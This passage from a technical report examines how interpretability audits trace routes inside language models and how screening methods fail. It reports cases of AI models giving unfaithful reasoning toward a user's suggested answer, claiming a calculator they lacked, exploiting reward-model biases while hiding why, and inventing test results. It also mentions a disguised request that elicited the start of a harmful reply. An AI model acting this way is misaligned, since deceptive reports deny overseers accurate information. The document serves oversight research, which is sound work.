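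According to the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's suggestion. Features for the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted 8 as the first digit after the decimal point. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" in the real model moved its response away from 0.8.

The researchers also changed the suggested answer, and each time the model produced reasoning that ended at the new suggestion. When they did the same with a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, although its reasoning sometimes included second-guessing.

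Changing the suggestion was enough to show that it influenced the answer. The graph and the suppression tests explained how. The model had used the suggestion to choose a false intermediate result, so its written reasoning was no evidence that the answer was right. An overseer who saw only that the answer had changed might have thought that the model did the calculation without using the suggestion and switched to the suggested answer only at the end.

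The graph did not show why the model attended to the suggestion, because the method keeps the attention weights fixed. This is a serious gap in a method for studying routing. In another case, a disguised request got the model to begin a harmful reply, which it broke off at the start of a new sentence. When the researchers suppressed the features for a new sentence with attention fixed, the model mostly went straight to a refusal. When they let attention respond to the change, the model continued the harmful reply. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

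Something missing from a graph is also hard to interpret. In a version of the cosine problem without a suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out that their method had missed one.

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure reflects their own judgement of whether they had learned something, so it isn't an error rate. The published cases are successes chosen from that quarter, and in the cosine case they already had a clear guess about what they would find. They warn that the method would be very likely to miss important safety-relevant computation, so finding no problem should count only slightly in a model's favour.

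The time required is another obstacle. A trained investigator usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time to check it by intervention. For 1,000 suspicious responses, that would be 1,000 to 2,000 hours before any checking. If the success rate carried over, about 250 of the graphs would be informative.

The tools are at least available to outsiders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes attribution graphs for popular models with downloadable weights. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have collaborated to replicate and extend the method.

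### What published audits have relied on

One way to test an auditing method is to give a model a hidden goal and see whether the method finds it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored it during training. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model often added such verses, though nobody had trained it on that habit, and it had learned not to reveal why.

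Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject. It was active in only one when they presented the same text without the dialogue format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that the features influenced the behaviour, but weaker evidence that an auditor could have found the goal, because the researchers knew what to look for.

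Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a public report on the model's testing, describes how auditors used an attribution graph to study a problem they had not planted. The model received a maths question and a tool that returned the wrong answer, 492. It told the user that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, so the auditors investigated whether the model was deliberately lying.

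The graph showed two competing routes to the answer. One came from the tool's result and promoted 492. The other, which was stronger, came from the user's question, where the model had already worked out 491 before calling the tool. Anthropic concluded that the model had copied its own earlier result, not changed the number to deceive.

The tester has much the same question about the note. The graph gives a plausible explanation, but the card describes no intervention to check it. The auditors could have replaced the feature for a number ending in 91 with one for a different ending, then checked whether the reported result changed.

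Knowing the route also didn't fully settle whether the model was honest. Features for deception became active after it had written 491. An *activation oracle*, a version of the model trained to describe recorded activity in words, also described a deceptive response at that point. Anthropic interprets this as the model recognising the discrepancy only after it had given the number.

More recent audits have relied heavily on descriptions of this kind. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic used interpretability to judge whether Claude Mythos 5 knew that some reckless actions were wrong as it took them. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator examined conversations that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. It used a network that turns the activity at a token into a written explanation to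 find where the explanation differed from what the model had written. People then reviewed the results.

In one conversation, the model couldn't run code but wrote that one of its strategies for a computer game had won "decisively" in its tests. The explanations of its activity at those words indicated that it had never run the tests. This evidence about what information the activity contains could help an overseer distinguish an invented result from an honest mistake, but it doesn't show which earlier information produced the false sentence.

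Other cases in the same audit come closer to a claim about routing. Sometimes the explanations suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before it wrote its reasoning about whether to take it. If so, the written reasoning may not have influenced the decision. To find out, the auditors could change the reasoning and see whether the action changed. An early sign of the decision isn't enough, because later reasoning might still have reversed it.

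We found no audit that used Granger causality, transfer entropy or DCM. The laboratory audits above all come from Anthropic, so we can infer little from them about what other companies or independent auditors do. A company that has its model's weights also has less reason to use these methods, since it can calculate contributions directly or intervene on the model.

### False reports among half a million pairs

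An auditor who used transfer entropy on a whole model would have a very large number of pairs of attention heads to test. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. In 507,904 pairs, one head is in an earlier layer than the other and so could influence it.

Suppose that 1% of these pairs, about 5,079, are real connections, and that transfer entropy is as accurate as it was on the evolved motion detectors, with a hit rate of 69.8% and a false-alarm rate of 6.4%. The expected numbers of reports are

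true reports = 0.698 × 5,079 ≈ 3,545

false reports = 0.064 × 502,825 ≈ 32,181

Only about 10% of the reported connections would be real. The result depends heavily on how common real connections are:

| Share of pairs that are real | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 355 | 32,473 | 1% |
| 1% | 3,545 | 32,181 | 10% |
| 10% | 35,452 | 29,255 | 55% |

With the rates from the sound-locating circuits instead, precision would be about 5% when 1% of the pairs are real. At the original hit rate, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% to raise precision to 50%, and below 0.08% to raise it to 90%.

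These figures are illustrative, because the error rates come from small evolved circuits and may not carry over to a language model, where no recording can cover every possible text. The share of real connections is also uncertain. Many heads may affect later ones slightly, so the share depends on how large an effect the auditor counts as a connection.

### Screening first, then intervening

A list with 90% false entries could still be useful if an auditor tested every entry by intervention, as Mechanistic Validity recommends. In the example above, the auditor would test 35,726 pairs instead of 507,904. If each test took one second, this would reduce the work from about six days to ten hours.

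Confirming the listed connections with patching would remove most of the false ones. If patching detected every real connection on the list but also wrongly confirmed 5% of the false ones, about 1,609 false connections would remain alongside the 3,545 real ones, and precision would rise from 10% to 69%. The actual improvement could be smaller because patching has problems with backup heads and artificial states.

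The weak point is the first step, which misses 1,534 real connections in this example. The second step cannot recover them. If each connection has a 69.8% chance of being listed and misses are independent, a route of three connections in a row has only a 34% chance of being listed in full.

These methods may also be more likely to miss the routes that matter most. Transfer entropy can miss XOR gates and exact duplicates, and a screen run on ordinary text may never activate a route that responds only to an attack. An overseer who approved a model because every listed connection looked harmless would be assuming that the untested connections were harmless too.

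Mechanistic Validity's version of the screen repeats the analysis on many random subsamples of the data and keeps only the connections that appear consistently. This reduces chance findings but not systematic errors. If two heads vary together because they read the same stream, the false connection between them will appear in nearly every subsample. The catalogue entry gives no results for the method, so there is no measured hit rate to replace the borrowed one.

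A fixed shortlist of attention heads can fail even when it is chosen through interventions. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) used activation patching on GPT-2 Small with 50 prompts like the Anna and Ben example, and kept the six heads with the largest average effects. Removing all six reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 22% on average. A head that was not on the list appeared in 82% of the failure cases, but adding it did not improve the overall score, which Mahale attributes to redundancy.

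In the control, removing six randomly chosen heads reduced the preference by 28.8%, slightly more than removing the selected heads did. The study is small, but it illustrates the risk of choosing components by their average effect and then using them to explain individual answers.

Auditors can estimate how many real connections a screen misses by also testing a random sample of the pairs it rejected. In the Llama example, about 0.3% of the rejected pairs are real connections. A sample of 1,000 would contain about three of them, too few for a reliable estimate. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 32 and add less than three hours at one second per test, but it would be unlikely to include a particular dangerous connection.

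Gradients are also a strong alternative to transfer entropy for the first step. They measure how much the output would change if a component's activity changed slightly, and an auditor can calculate them for every component of a model with little more computation than running the prompt takes. They can estimate the effects of patching on the response under investigation, while transfer entropy gives an average over many texts. The gradient method in the MIB benchmark did well on both the known circuit and ordinary models. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for auditing Claude Mythos Preview, the company already uses gradients to identify causally important features.

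Gradients can still miss a route when small changes have little effect, as happens when the model is almost certain of its answer. An auditor could therefore add a second screen that fails in different ways. Transfer entropy might be worth including if tests showed that it finds real connections that gradients miss. Investigators who have only stored activity can't calculate gradients or carry out the confirming interventions, so transfer entropy would leave them with a list of possible connections they couldn't confirm.
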